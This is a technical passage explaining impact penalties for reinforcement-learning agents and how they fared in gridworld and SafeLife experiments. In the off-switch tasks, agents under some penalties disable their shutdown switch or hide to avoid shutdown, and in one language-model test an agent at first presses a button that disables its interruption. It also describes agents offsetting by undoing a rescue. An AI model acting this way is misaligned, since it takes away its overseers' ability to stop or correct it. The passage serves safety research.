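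People can check only so many items on the list. In the comments, the defender imagines ten checkers who can each do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day without getting sloppy, for a total of 440 items. If the agent notices a catastrophic act but its estimate of the danger places it 1,000th on the list, the act will slip through on any day when the agent is allowed to do anything. He raises this as an objection to the learned approach, in which a poor predictor would produce a huge number of false alarms, but a list sorted by size has the same limit. Small effects can also be more dangerous than large ones. In the chemical plant that Lindner and colleagues describe, a little toxic waste would rank below a large amount of harmless oxygen.

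If operators can exempt an effect from the penalty by approving it, an agent that plans ahead may try to lower its penalty by getting them to approve more than they should, or by choosing plans whose side effects they are likely to approve by mistake. Yudkowsky says designers would have to make the agent indifferent to which answer the operators give, but he offers no method for this.

Operators may also approve a plan and later regret it. Yudkowsky describes abortable plans, which people can stop halfway with little lasting effect. For example, an AI that painted cars with nanomachines would give every machine, including every copy, a quiet self-destruct button. The AI would have to choose a plan that minimized the combined impact of the steps already carried out and the abort itself. Operators who noticed the machines spreading in time could then stop them, even if nobody had recognized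 the danger on the list.

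## How does judging one step at a time remove the motive to offset?

The agent has a reason to break the vase it rescued only while it is still being penalized for the rescue. The stepwise inaction baseline ends that penalty after one step, without anyone having to separate wanted effects from unwanted ones.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the baseline under that name. The comparison world leaves out only the agent's latest action and keeps the effects of all earlier ones. Krakovna and colleagues adopted the baseline in the 2019 version of their reachability paper, where the comparison state at step *t* is written *s*ₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾. The number in brackets is the last step on which the agent acted as it chose, so the initial inaction baseline is *s*ₜ⁽⁰⁾.

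An agent that takes the null action therefore incurs no penalty, because it does the same thing in the comparison world. Once it has rescued the vase, it can stand still.

Turner and colleagues also link each baseline to an assumption about why the world suits people. For the starting-state baseline, the assumption is that things were in good order when the agent was switched on. For the initial inaction baseline, it is that processes already under way would have put them in good order. For the stepwise baseline, it is that people and other processes keep adjusting to what the agent does, so the adjusted world becomes the standard of comparison.

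### One penalty for each change

In the earlier vase example, the agent got 50 for saving the vase and lost 1 for each step on which the vase differed from the one in the baseline. If only the baseline changes, the agent loses 1 when it lifts the vase and nothing while it stands still afterwards, so it ends with 49.

If the agent instead puts the vase back, its action is compared with a world in which the agent stood still and the vase stayed safe. The agent is penalized another 1 and ends with 48. It gets no penalty when the vase later falls off the end, because by then the vase is falling in the comparison world too.

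The earlier condition for undoing a result was *c* < β*d*(*n* − *m*), where *c* is the cost of undoing it, and *n* and *m* are the numbers of steps on which the agent pays if it leaves the result alone or undoes it. Here the agent pays for the rescue once in either case, so *n* and *m* are both 1 and the right-hand side is zero. Undoing the result also carries a penalty of its own, β*d*′. The condition becomes

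*c* < −β*d*′

which cannot hold unless the agent gets something else out of undoing its work.

Raising the weight β now makes undoing less attractive, whereas under the initial inaction baseline it made undoing more attractive:

| Penalty per change | Leave the vase safe | Put the vase back | Advantage of putting it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.5 | 49 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 49 | 48 | −1 |
| 3 | 47 | 44 | −3 |
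| 12 | 38 | 26 | −12 |
| 60 | −10 | −70 | −60 |

The agent saves the vase and leaves it alone at any penalty below 50, and does nothing above 50. A cautious designer who starts with a high β and lowers it will see the agent go from doing nothing to saving the vase, with no stage in between where it saves the vase and then smashes it. The length of the episode doesn't change this, because saving the vase is worth 49 whether the episode lasts 20 steps or forever.

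The same reasoning applies to the town where the agent cures cancer. Once the cure is in use, the default is 800 deaths a year. An agent that kills 200 people raises the figure to 1,000 and is penalized for the difference of 200. The reasoning also applies to the old wall by the river. If the agent receives its impact penalty ten years after building the wall, the comparison world contains the wall and the 300 houses behind it, and the agent would be penalized for washing them away.

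Under the stepwise baseline, the agent gains nothing by undoing a change for which it has already been penalized. But it may still arrange things in advance so that a later action incurs a smaller penalty, as Turner acknowledged when he first proposed attainable utility. Lindner and colleagues' conclusion that the baseline removes all incentives to offset is therefore slightly too strong.

The gridworld results fit the argument. In the Vase gridworld, every deviation measure that Krakovna and colleagues tried did well with the stepwise baseline. In a similar test by Turner and colleagues, the agent left the rescued vase alone, while a variant with the initial inaction baseline put it back where it would break. An agent with no impact penalty also did well in both gridworlds, so these tests can show that the stepwise penalty doesn't introduce a motive to break the vase, but not that it prevents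 any harm.

### The vase dropped from a tower

The stepwise baseline treats whatever the agent has already set in motion as the default. This protects the rescued vase, but it also hides delayed effects. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. Suppose the agent lets go on step 1, then stands still, and the vase hits the ground on step 3.

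| | Actual world | Stepwise inaction baseline | Difference in broken vases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: the agent lets go | whole, in the air | whole, in the agent's hand | 0 |
| Step 2: it stands still | whole, in the air | whole, in the air | 0 |
| Step 3: it stands still | broken | broken | 0 |

On step 1, the penalty may reflect that the vase has moved, but nothing has broken yet. The vase breaks on step 3, but it would have broken on that step whatever the agent did, so the agent never receives a penalty for the breakage.

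How easily a delayed effect escapes the penalty depends on the deviation measure. Relative reachability compares which states the agent could still bring about, so it may detect the loss early. If nobody can catch the falling vase, every state with a whole vase back on the roof becomes unreachable as soon as the agent lets go, and the measure counts that loss on step 1. It is less reliable when the agent could still prevent the harm but isn't going to. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. One step later the agent could still take the vase off, so states with a whole vase are still reachable, and the agent can let it fall.

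Turner and colleagues work through a case of this kind in which an agent will shut down unless it disables an off-switch within its first two steps. For simplicity, they measure the agent's attainable utility with a single reward, which is 1 for every step on which the agent is still running. In their experiments, each step counts 99.6% as much as the one before, so disabling the switch at once is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Under their formula, doing nothing is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step and keep running. The penalty for disabling the switch is the difference between these values, which is only 1. If the agent instead kept doing nothing, it would shut down and receive no more of this reward, so a comparison with that outcome would give a penalty of 250.

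The weakness appeared in their gridworld for this case, where an agent that compared only one step disabled its off-switch unless the penalty's weight was above 1. Raising the weight was no solution, because at weights that high, agents in the other gridworlds did not finish any task that ended the episode. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* still uses the one-step formula to define the attainable utility penalty, and lets the designer choose the baseline action.

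### Looking ahead with inaction rollouts

Both groups fixed this weakness by having the agent look further ahead before it scores an action. An inaction rollout is a forecast of what follows from a state if the agent does nothing from then on. The penalty compares a rollout from the state the agent's action led to with one from the baseline state. A comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* describes the first as the agent's action followed by some number of null actions, and the second as null actions throughout. When the agent lets go of the vase, the first forecast soon contains a broken vase while the second still has a whole one in the agent's hand, so the agent receives the penalty for the breakage on step 1, before the vase breaks.

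Turner and colleagues compare the two forecasts at a single later moment, which is time step 9 in their experiments. In one forecast, the agent takes the action and then does nothing until that step. In the other, it does nothing the whole time. The agent compares what it could achieve from the end of each forecast. With this method, their agent did not interfere with its off-switch. The length of the forecast did not affect their results as long as it covered the relevant events.

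This is simple to compute, but it misses any effect that appears after the chosen moment. It can also miss an effect that has ended by then, such as a blocked road that has cleared. A designer has to know roughly how long harms take to appear, which is easy in a gridworld where episodes last 20 steps but much harder with a chemical leaking into groundwater.

Krakovna and colleagues instead compare the forecasts at every later moment, giving less weight to moments further away. Let *V*(*s*) be some value of the state *s*, such as how easily the agent can reach a particular other state from it. They define the rollout value as

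*RV*(*s*) = (1 − γ) · [*V*(*s*₀) + γ*V*(*s*₁) + γ²*V*(*s*₂) + …]

where *s*₀ is *s* itself, *s*₁ is the state after one null action, *s*₂ the state after two, and so on. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. The factor (1 − γ) makes the weights add up to 1, so a rollout value is a weighted average of the values along the forecast. The penalty compares the rollout value of the actual state with that of the baseline state, and it does this for each kind of value the deviation measure uses.

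The agent doesn't have to add up an endless series. If *I*(*s*) is the state that follows from *s* when the agent does nothing, then

*RV*(*s*) = (1 − γ) · *V*(*s*) + γ · *RV*(*I*(*s*))

(The paper prints this with (1 − γ) multiplying both terms, which doesn't match its definition of the sum.) The shortcut requires a deterministic environment, where each state has exactly one successor under the null action. Krakovna and colleagues had no stepwise results of their own for the off-switch gridworld because it isn't deterministic.

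In the tower example, let *V* be 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it is broken, and let γ be 0.9. A broken vase stays broken, so its rollout value is 0. One step before the vase lands, the rollout value is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. Just after the agent lets go, it is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. A vase that stays in the agent's hand has a rollout value of 1, so the deviation for letting go is 1 − 0.19 = 0.81. On the next step the agent stands still, so the two forecasts are identical and it receives no further penalty.

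In general, if the vase breaks *k* steps after the agent lets go, the deviation is γᵏ. The following table compares this with the other two methods, taking the single later moment to be nine steps after the release:

| Steps until the vase breaks | No rollout | One later moment | All later moments, γ = 0.9 | All later moments, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
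| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.00003 | 0.37 |

With discounting, the penalty for a harm shrinks gradually as the harm gets further away, so there is no fixed date after which harms go unpenalized. But at γ = 0.9, a harm 100 steps away adds almost nothing to the penalty. A designer who cares about slow harms needs a γ close to 1, and then much of the penalty depends on forecasts of the distant future.

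Looking ahead does not bring back the motive to offset. Suppose the agent lifts the vase off the conveyor belt one step before it would have fallen, with γ at 0.9 and β at 10. The rollout value is 1 for the rescued vase and 0.1 for the vase in the baseline. If the measure counts improvements as well as losses, the agent's penalty is 9. Standing still afterwards adds no penalty, while putting the vase back so that it breaks two steps later adds another 8.1. The agent ends with 41 if it leaves the vase alone and 32.9 if it puts it back.

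The penalty for rescuing the vase now takes into account that the vase would otherwise have broken. A cure for cancer would likewise carry a single penalty that covers its forecast effects on the death rate. If β is high enough, the agent will refuse to develop the cure. But if it does develop it, it will have no reason to kill anybody afterwards to bring the death rate back up.

### What the forecasts require

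Even perfect rollouts miss some harms, which led Krakovna and colleagues to recommend the initial inaction baseline again in 2020. An agent may also be able to escape the penalty by acting through a second agent. A more basic difficulty is that the method needs a way to produce its forecasts.

The one-step comparison doesn't require a model of the world. One version of Turner and colleagues' agent learned purely by trial and error what it could achieve after each action and after the null action. That version passed the conveyor belt test but disabled its off-switch. A rollout needs a model that predicts how the world develops while the agent does nothing. The model needn't cover the agent's other actions, but it must work from any state the agent might create, including states nobody has seen before.

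In the main experiments, Krakovna and colleagues gave the agents that used rollouts perfect models, taking the outcomes of null actions directly from the simulator. They left learning those outcomes to future work. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues tried learned outcomes with a related method that runs the baseline from the start of the episode. Their agent recorded what happened when it took the null action in a given state. If it had never taken the null action in a state, it assumed that state would stay the same. The results were similar to those with an exact model.

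That assumption is reasonable in a gridworld where most objects stay put, but it fails for the falling vase. An agent that has never stood still after dropping a vase would predict that the vase will hang in the air, so it would expect no breakage and no penalty. It would have to drop one to learn otherwise from its own experience. That may be acceptable for a vase, but people would not want an agent to learn about explosives this way.

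Random events make forecasting even harder. The 2020 paper gives the example of a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere when the person is going to knock it over, and it should not break the vase itself in the other 90% of cases. An average forecast, which gives the vase a 90% chance of surviving, is the wrong comparison in both cases because the agent needs to know what was going to happen on this occasion. A simulator can provide this by replaying the same random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do it outside a simulator. They make this point about the initial inaction baseline, but it applies equally to rollouts.

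A better model can also make the agent less useful. Yudkowsky's early objection, that the effects of small acts spread through chaotic systems, applies here too. Lindner and colleagues point out that in such an environment, an agent with the stepwise baseline would be heavily penalized even for ordinary actions such as moving around. They expect the problem to be worse for agents that predict well. Rollouts make it worse because they give small differences more time to grow. An agent with a crude model would expect a walk across the room to have no effect outdoors, while one with an excellent model might foresee that the walk would change next month's weather and be penalized for it. A lower γ would reduce that penalty, but it would reduce the penalty for a harm due next month by just as much.

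## What do relative reachability and attainable utility measure, and what did the experiments show?

The examples so far have assigned a number to the difference between a whole vase and a broken one. A working agent needs a deviation measure that computes such a number for any two states, including states its designers never thought about. Relative reachability and attainable utility both compute it from what the agent could still do. Breaking a vase takes away everything the agent could have done with a whole one, so its designers don't have to tell it that vases matter.

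### Reachability and unreachability

Reachability is a score between 0 and 1 for how easily the agent can get from one state to another. Krakovna and colleagues define it as

*R*(*x* ; *y*) = max E[γᵣᴺ]

Here *N* is the number of steps the agent takes to get from state *x* to state *y*, E is the average over chance events, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could behave. The discount γᵣ, which is separate from the γ used in inaction rollouts, makes distant states count for less. If γᵣ is 0.99, a state five steps away scores 0.99⁵ = 0.95, a state 100 steps away scores 0.37, and a state the agent can never reach scores 0. If γᵣ is 1, the number of steps doesn't matter, and the score is the probability that the agent can reach the state, which is called undiscounted reachability.

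The simplest deviation measure built on this score is unreachability, which is how hard it is to get from the actual state *s* back to the baseline state *s*′:

*d*(*s* ; *s*′) = 1 − *R*(*s* ; *s*′)

Suppose an agent opens a door and would need two steps to close it. Discounted unreachability is 1 − 0.98 = 0.02, and undiscounted unreachability is 0. If the agent breaks a vase that nobody can mend, both versions give 1. They also give 1 for a hundred broken vases, because 1 is the maximum. If the baseline is the state at the start of the episode, an agent that has broken one vase therefore has no reason to spare the other 99.

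### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues designed relative reachability to tell one vase from a hundred. It checks every possible state *x*, not just the baseline state, and averages how much harder each has become to reach:

*d*(*s* ; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) · Σ max(*R*(*s*′ ; *x*) − *R*(*s* ; *x*), 0)

The sum runs over all |*S*| states. Their worked example is a world containing only two vases, which has four states: both whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. The baseline is the state with both vases whole, from which the agent can reach all four states. The scores below are undiscounted.

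| What the agent has broken | States it can still reach | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The first vase | 2 of 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both vases | 1 of 4 | 1 | 0.75 |

In the same example, suppose the agent has broken only the first vase, while in the baseline only the second is broken. The agent can reach two states from either position, so a measure that only counted reachable states would give 0. Relative reachability gives 0.25, because the agent can no longer reach the state in which only the second vase is broken, and a new option does not make up for a lost one. Krakovna and colleagues make the same argument against penalizing a drop in empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future. An agent could destroy the sushi on the conveyor belt, put a vase in its place and end up with as much empowerment as before.

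But the penalty grows little after the first few broken vases. If the world contains many vases, an agent that breaks *k* of them can reach only 1/2ᵏ of the states it could reach before, so the penalty is 1 − 1/2ᵏ. One broken vase gives a penalty of 0.5, ten give 0.999 and a hundred give just under 1. The measure ranks these outcomes correctly, but a hundred broken vases count for less than twice as much as one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback, which would bring human preferences back into the measure.

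### Attainable utility

Attainable utility replaces the list of states with a list of other rewards that the agent could have been given. The agent does not pursue these rewards. It only estimates how much of each it could earn if it tried, and the measure averages how far those amounts have moved from the baseline:

*d*(*s* ; *s*′) = (1/|*𝓡*|) · Σ |*V*ᵣ(*s*′) − *V*ᵣ(*s*)|

The sum runs over the |*𝓡*| rewards in the list, and *V*ᵣ(*s*) is the highest discounted total of reward *r* that the agent could collect from state *s*. In the two-vase example, we can use three invented rewards that each give 1 point per step while some condition holds. If each step counts 90% as much as the one before, a point on every step forever has a discounted total of 10.

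| The reward pays while | Both vases whole | First vase broken | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first vase is whole | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| the second vase is whole | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| the first vase is broken | 9 | 10 | +1 |

The last reward is worth 9 while both vases are whole because the agent would need one step to break the first. The absolute changes add up to 11, so the attainable utility penalty for breaking the first vase is 11/3, or about 3.7.

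Attainable utility compares almost the same things as relative reachability when its list contains one reward for each state, and that reward is 1 if the agent reaches the state and 0 otherwise. With a longer list, it can also measure things that reachability doesn't, such as how long the agent can keep a machine running.

### Counting only losses, or all changes

Relative reachability as defined above ignores any state that has become easier to reach, a rule Krakovna and colleagues call truncation. Attainable utility instead uses the absolute difference, so gains count as much as losses. A designer can combine either rule with either measure. In the table above, truncation would drop the gain of 1 and give 10/3 instead of 11/3.

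Turner and colleagues defend penalizing an agent for gaining abilities with the example of an agent that people are about to switch off. If it does nothing, it shuts down and can no longer achieve anything. If it hides in the factory, it keeps all its abilities, which counts as a gain compared with the baseline. A truncated measure would not penalize it for hiding, but an absolute one would. Krakovna and colleagues accept this but point out that penalizing gains also makes it harder for the agent to bring about desirable changes.

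Rescuing the vase is one of those desirable changes, but under these measures it resembles escaping shutdown, because both acts preserve options that would have disappeared had the agent done nothing. A truncated measure penalizes neither act much, while an absolute measure penalizes both.

### The Box gridworld

Krakovna and colleagues took their test for ordinary side effects from AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017. A box stands between the agent and its goal. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it will be stuck permanently, or walk around and push it to the right, where the agent can still move it. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 50, and each move subtracts 1. The route that pushes the box into the corner takes five moves and earns 45, while the safer route takes seven and earns 43.

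Unreachability gives both routes the maximum penalty of 1, because the agent can't restore the exact starting state after either one. After pushing the box to the right, the agent could push it back, but it would then be standing on the other side of the box. On AXRP, Krakovna granted that this is partly an artefact of the gridworld, but thought it pointed to something important, because irreversibility comes in degrees. For example, a box against a wall can still slide along it, while a box in a corner can't move at all.

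Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the gridworld has 100 states, and that the agent loses access to 20 of them by pushing the box right and 70 by pushing it into the corner. If the penalty applies once, relative reachability makes the shortcut worth 45 − 0.7β and the safer route 43 − 0.2β, so the agent takes the safer route when β is above 4. Under unreachability, the routes are worth 45 − β and 43 − β, so the shortcut stays ahead by 2 at any β.

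The experimental results were consistent with this. A score of 1 meant the desired behaviour, and 0 meant a box ended up in the corner. The agent with no penalty scored 0, as did the agent with the unreachability penalty under all three baselines. Agents penalised using relative reachability or attainable utility scored close to 1 under all three.

### How Krakovna and colleagues ran the tests

The agents used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates of the long-run reward for each action in each state and updates the table after every move. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes. It began by acting at random, acted less and less randomly over the first 9,000 episodes, and always took the action it rated best in the last 1,000. The scores are averages over 20 runs with different random seeds.

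Krakovna and colleagues tested eight versions of the deviation measure. Two used unreachability, with and without discounting. Four used relative reachability, with and without discounting and with either truncation or absolute differences. The last two used discounted attainable utility, one with truncation and one with absolute differences. They left out undiscounted attainable utility because it had convergence problems. Combining the eight versions with three baselines gave 24 penalties. With the stepwise inaction baseline, the penalties also used inaction rollouts to catch delayed effects.

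In the Sushi gridworld, where the danger is that the agent takes a person's food, the choice of baseline determined the outcome, and discounting and truncation made little difference. The results in the Vase gridworld were more complicated.

### Why some versions broke the vase

All eight versions kept the vase safe under the stepwise inaction baseline and the starting-state baseline, in which the vase is whole. Under the initial inaction baseline, in which the vase has fallen off the belt and broken, the result depended on the version.

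A world with only two states, vase whole and vase broken, is enough to explain most of the pattern. Suppose the agent has just rescued the vase and would need five steps to put it back and let it break. In the baseline, the vase is already broken and nobody can repair it. With γᵣ at 0.99, the broken-vase state has a reachability of 1 from the baseline and 0.951 from the actual world. For the whole-vase state, the values are 0 from the baseline and 1 from the actual world.

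The next table gives the penalty that each version would apply on every step while the vase stays safe, and what the agent did in the real gridworld. The attainable utility penalties use two other rewards: one gives 1 point per step while the vase is whole, and the other gives 1 point per step while it is broken. These penalties are larger because they add up points over time.

| Deviation measure | Penalty per step in the two-state example | Behaviour in the Vase gridworld |
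|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, undiscounted | 0 | leaves the vase safe |
| Unreachability, discounted | 0.049 | puts it back |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, truncated | 0 | leaves the vase safe |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, absolute | 0.5 | puts it back |
| Relative reachability, discounted, truncated | 0.025 | puts it back |
| Relative reachability, discounted, absolute | 0.52 | puts it back |
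| Attainable utility, discounted, truncated | 2.5 | sometimes leaves it safe |
| Attainable utility, discounted, absolute | 52.5 | puts it back |

Discounted relative reachability with truncation is the most surprising failure. This version ignores that the agent now has a whole vase and penalizes it only for making a broken vase slightly harder to obtain. That penalty is still enough to make the agent break the vase. The agent scored 0 even at the best β that Krakovna and colleagues tried, because moves don't reduce the reward in this gridworld and lowering β never fully removes the incentive to break the vase.

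Undiscounted relative reachability with truncation avoids the failure because it never penalizes a change the agent could reverse, such as the rescue. The exception in the table is truncated attainable utility, which should have offset every time. Krakovna and colleagues suspect it did not because the agent's estimates had not converged.

The drawback is that a measure that ignores every reversible change would let an agent carry all the furniture in a house into the garden, as long as it could carry it back. Krakovna and colleagues therefore say that a penalty meant to cover reversible changes too must use the stepwise baseline.

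The solution also depends on the rescue being exactly reversible, which is easy in a gridworld where nobody remembers anything. Suppose the vase's owner sees that it has survived. The agent can then no longer reach a state where the vase is broken and the owner never saw it saved, although it could in the baseline. The measure would count this as a lasting loss, so the agent would have a reason to break the vase before the owner came in.

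Under the stepwise baseline, these details stop mattering once the vase is safe, because standing still never carries a penalty.

### The off-switch task

Krakovna and colleagues also ran the off-switch task from Turner and colleagues, in which the agent must disable a switch to keep the episode from ending before it reaches its goal. The desired behaviour is to leave the switch alone.

All eight versions left the switch alone under the starting-state baseline, probably because disabling it is irreversible. Under the initial inaction baseline, the truncated versions of relative reachability and attainable utility disabled the switch. The absolute versions left it alone, as Turner and colleagues' argument about shutdown predicts, and so did unreachability. Krakovna and colleagues note that this pattern does not hold in a different gridworld where an interruption freezes the agent without ending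 the episode.

Under the initial inaction baseline, every measure fails at least one of the four tasks. With the unreachability measure, the agent pushes the box into the corner. With the absolute versions of relative reachability and attainable utility, it breaks the vase it rescued, and with the truncated versions, it disables the off-switch. Rescuing the vase and escaping shutdown both count as gains over this baseline. A designer who wants the agent to accept shutdown therefore has to penalize gains, but that penalty also gives the agent a reason to undo the rescue.

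The stepwise baseline makes it possible to penalize gains without causing offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues had no stepwise results for the off-switch task, but Turner and colleagues did.

### How far these results can be trusted

The agents with inaction baselines had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing. They also compared every pair of states, which is possible only in a tiny world. Twenty objects that can each be whole or broken give about a million states and a trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues propose using a sample of representative states instead. They also define a form of reachability that gives partial credit for reaching a state similar to the target, since an agent in a large world will rarely reach the same state twice.

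The agents had to learn from experience which states they could reach. Each agent started by treating every state as unreachable from every other, and added a route only after observing the moves that made it up. An agent in an unfamiliar place would therefore underestimate its options and could destroy some without noticing. The update rule also assumed that each action always has the same result.

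The tuning of β also limits the results. Krakovna and colleagues kept the best of eight values for each penalty in each gridworld, so a pass means only that at least one of the eight worked there. No single value might work in every gridworld, and a designer without the hidden performance score might not be able to find one that works. The failures are more informative because even the best of the eight values failed.

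Krakovna said on AXRP that in her first version of the Vase gridworld, the agent kept putting the vase on the belt and taking it off again to collect the reward each time. She changed the layout so the agent could not catch up with a vase it had put back, which she called "a bit of a hack". By 2021 she was less excited about this test and thought a better reward would have prevented the problem.

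### Turner and colleagues' gridworlds

Turner and colleagues ran five gridworld tasks in 2019. Three are the off-switch task, the vase rescue, and the Box task under another name. In the fourth, the agent must avoid bumping into a person who paces back and forth, and in the fifth, it must not stop a pallet that is on its way to someone. The agent earns 1 point for completing the task, and its hidden performance score drops by 2 if it causes the side effect.

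The attainable utility penalty used 30 other rewards, drawn at random, each of which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every state. None of them related to boxes or vases. The agent spent 4,000 episodes exploring at random and another 2,000 acting mostly on what it had learned. All the agents then planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model, except the agent with no penalty and a version that learned without a model.

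| Agent | Box in corner | Pacing person | Off-switch | Rescued vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Attainable utility, full version | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Same, without a model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Same, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Same, initial inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
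| Same, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

The full version combines the stepwise baseline, absolute differences and rollouts, and changing any one of these made the agent fail at least one task. The last row does not compare the two measures fairly, because relative reachability ran with the initial inaction baseline and truncation. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tasks with the same baseline and difference rule as their own agent.

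The results mostly agree with those of Krakovna and colleagues, which is useful because the two groups wrote separate implementations. With the starting-state baseline, however, Krakovna and colleagues' agents left the off-switch alone, while Turner and colleagues' agent disabled it. The penalty weight may explain this difference. Turner and colleagues used a weight of 0.67 in this comparison and report that their agent leaves the switch alone only at weights above 1, while Krakovna and colleagues were free to choose a much larger weight.

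The threshold of 1 follows from how Turner and colleagues scale the penalty. They divide the total change in attainable utility by the total that the agent could attain by doing nothing. Reaching the goal ends the episode, and the agent can then earn none of the other rewards, so the change equals that total and the scaled penalty is exactly 1. With a weight of λ, reaching the goal is worth 1 − λ, which is negative at any weight above 1, even if the agent causes no harm on the way.

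Five random rewards were enough to keep the agent from pushing the box into the corner. Turner and colleagues take this result, from a world with only dozens of states, as evidence that an agent's abilities to earn different rewards tend to rise and fall together, so preserving its ability to earn a few arbitrary rewards also preserves its ability to earn the one the designers care about.

The vase task tests offsetting directly, but none of the five tasks tests splitting. A single push traps the box and a single collision harms the person, so the agent cannot divide either harm into smaller steps.

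### SafeLife

*Conservative Agency* and the relative reachability paper left open whether either measure would work in a larger world. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced harder environments and concluded that both measures needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds. The environments build on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent moves around the grid and can create or destroy cells. It can also disturb a pattern just by walking up to it, because the agent stops cells next to it from being born or dying.

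Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested attainable utility on four SafeLife tasks in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. The agent earns reward for grey cells in marked areas in three tasks and for removing red cells in the fourth. Fragile green patterns stand in the way but don't affect the task reward. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of an episode with those that would have existed if the agent had not interfered. A perfect score is 0, and disturbing one pattern typically adds 4.

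These worlds have billions of states, too many for the agent to keep in a table. Instead, the agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into a single number, which served as the only reward besides the task's own. The agent spent the next million steps learning how much of this reward it could attain. It then trained on the real task for 3.9 million steps while the penalty weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The penalty compared each action with the null action and used no inaction rollout.

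Each task generally had four sets of eight random environments, with five runs per set. The following results compare the agent with one that used the same learning algorithm, PPO, without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Creating grey cells, easy version | 28% | higher |
| Creating grey cells, more green patterns | 63% | lower |
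| Creating grey cells, with random sources of yellow cells | 39% | 111% |
| Removing red cells | about 75% | about the same |

The penalty reduced side effects in every task, and in two of them the agents also earned a higher reward, which the researchers suggest may be because the penalty happened to guide their learning. The reductions varied a lot, though. On the easy task, the same default settings left 28% of the side effects in one set of runs and just over half in another. The agents were also tested in the environments where they had trained. When every training episode used a new environment, the penalty still reduced side effects, but the scores were generally worse.

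The experiments also tested a cruder penalty, which counted how many cells differed from the start of the episode. It is a version of the starting-state baseline. In the static tasks, it often reduced side effects more than attainable utility did, but the agent earned less reward. In the task with random sources of yellow cells, where the world keeps changing by itself, the agent wandered about and usually earned nothing.

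One reason attainable utility interferes less with ordinary work is that it penalizes reversible actions lightly. Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent can get from either of two states to the other within *k* steps, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then no attainable utility can differ between them by more than

(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

The SafeLife experiments used a discount of 0.97, which makes this 4.7 for a change the agent can reverse in five steps and at most 33 for an irreversible one. An agent could therefore move a crate out of its way and incur only a small penalty.

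Using four or eight rewards made side effects worse than using one, even though more rewards should give a fuller picture of what the agent can do. The researchers had no firm explanation and called for better ways to interpret what the agent had learned. A final weight of 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

SafeLife does not test offsetting. Tasks with grey cells reward the agent for maintaining those cells, so it would lose reward by undoing its work, and the side-effect score covers only green cells. SafeLife comes somewhat closer to testing splitting, because episodes can last for hundreds of steps and the final score includes damage from every step. But a score of 8 could come from one bad decision or from a long series of small disturbances, and no task was designed to encourage the agent to cause damage gradually. *Safety Aware Reinforcement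 Learning (SARL)* (2020) also moved the study of side effects from gridworlds to SafeLife.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

The experiments above are six or seven years old, and more recent work has adapted these penalties for other purposes. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* combines the stepwise baseline with a penalty on negative effects only. In Turner and colleagues' gridworld, penalizing only negative effects led the agent to disable its off-switch. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts β times a harm rate, measured against a reference action, from the outcome of each decision. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* applies the attainable utility formula to language-model agents but replaces the other rewards with scores from overseers, such as smaller language models.

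The gridworlds are still in use. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, gave the Box task to two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models received a description of the grid and its rules but no hint about safety. When prompted to reason step by step, both typically took the shortcut and trapped the box in the corner. Letting them reflect on their reward between attempts did not help, and one produced the rule "never move away from the goal's direction".

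Gallego then added a warning that marked each dangerous step without explaining the danger. Within a few rounds, both models typically took the longer route. In a different off-switch gridworld, where an interruption freezes the agent half the time, Claude at first went four moves out of its way to press a button that disables the interruption. With the warnings, it did not press the button. Gallego did not test an impact penalty. The warnings for the Box task came from a hidden performance score, the same kind of information that Krakovna and colleagues used to choose β.

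## What harms does a stepwise penalty fail to charge for?

In the gridworlds where the stepwise inaction baseline did well, nothing bad happens if the agent stands still after finishing its task. But in many real tasks, the agent has to start something that will do harm unless it acts again later, as a driver does by pulling out into traffic. The stepwise baseline handles such tasks badly, even when the agent's inaction rollouts are perfectly accurate.

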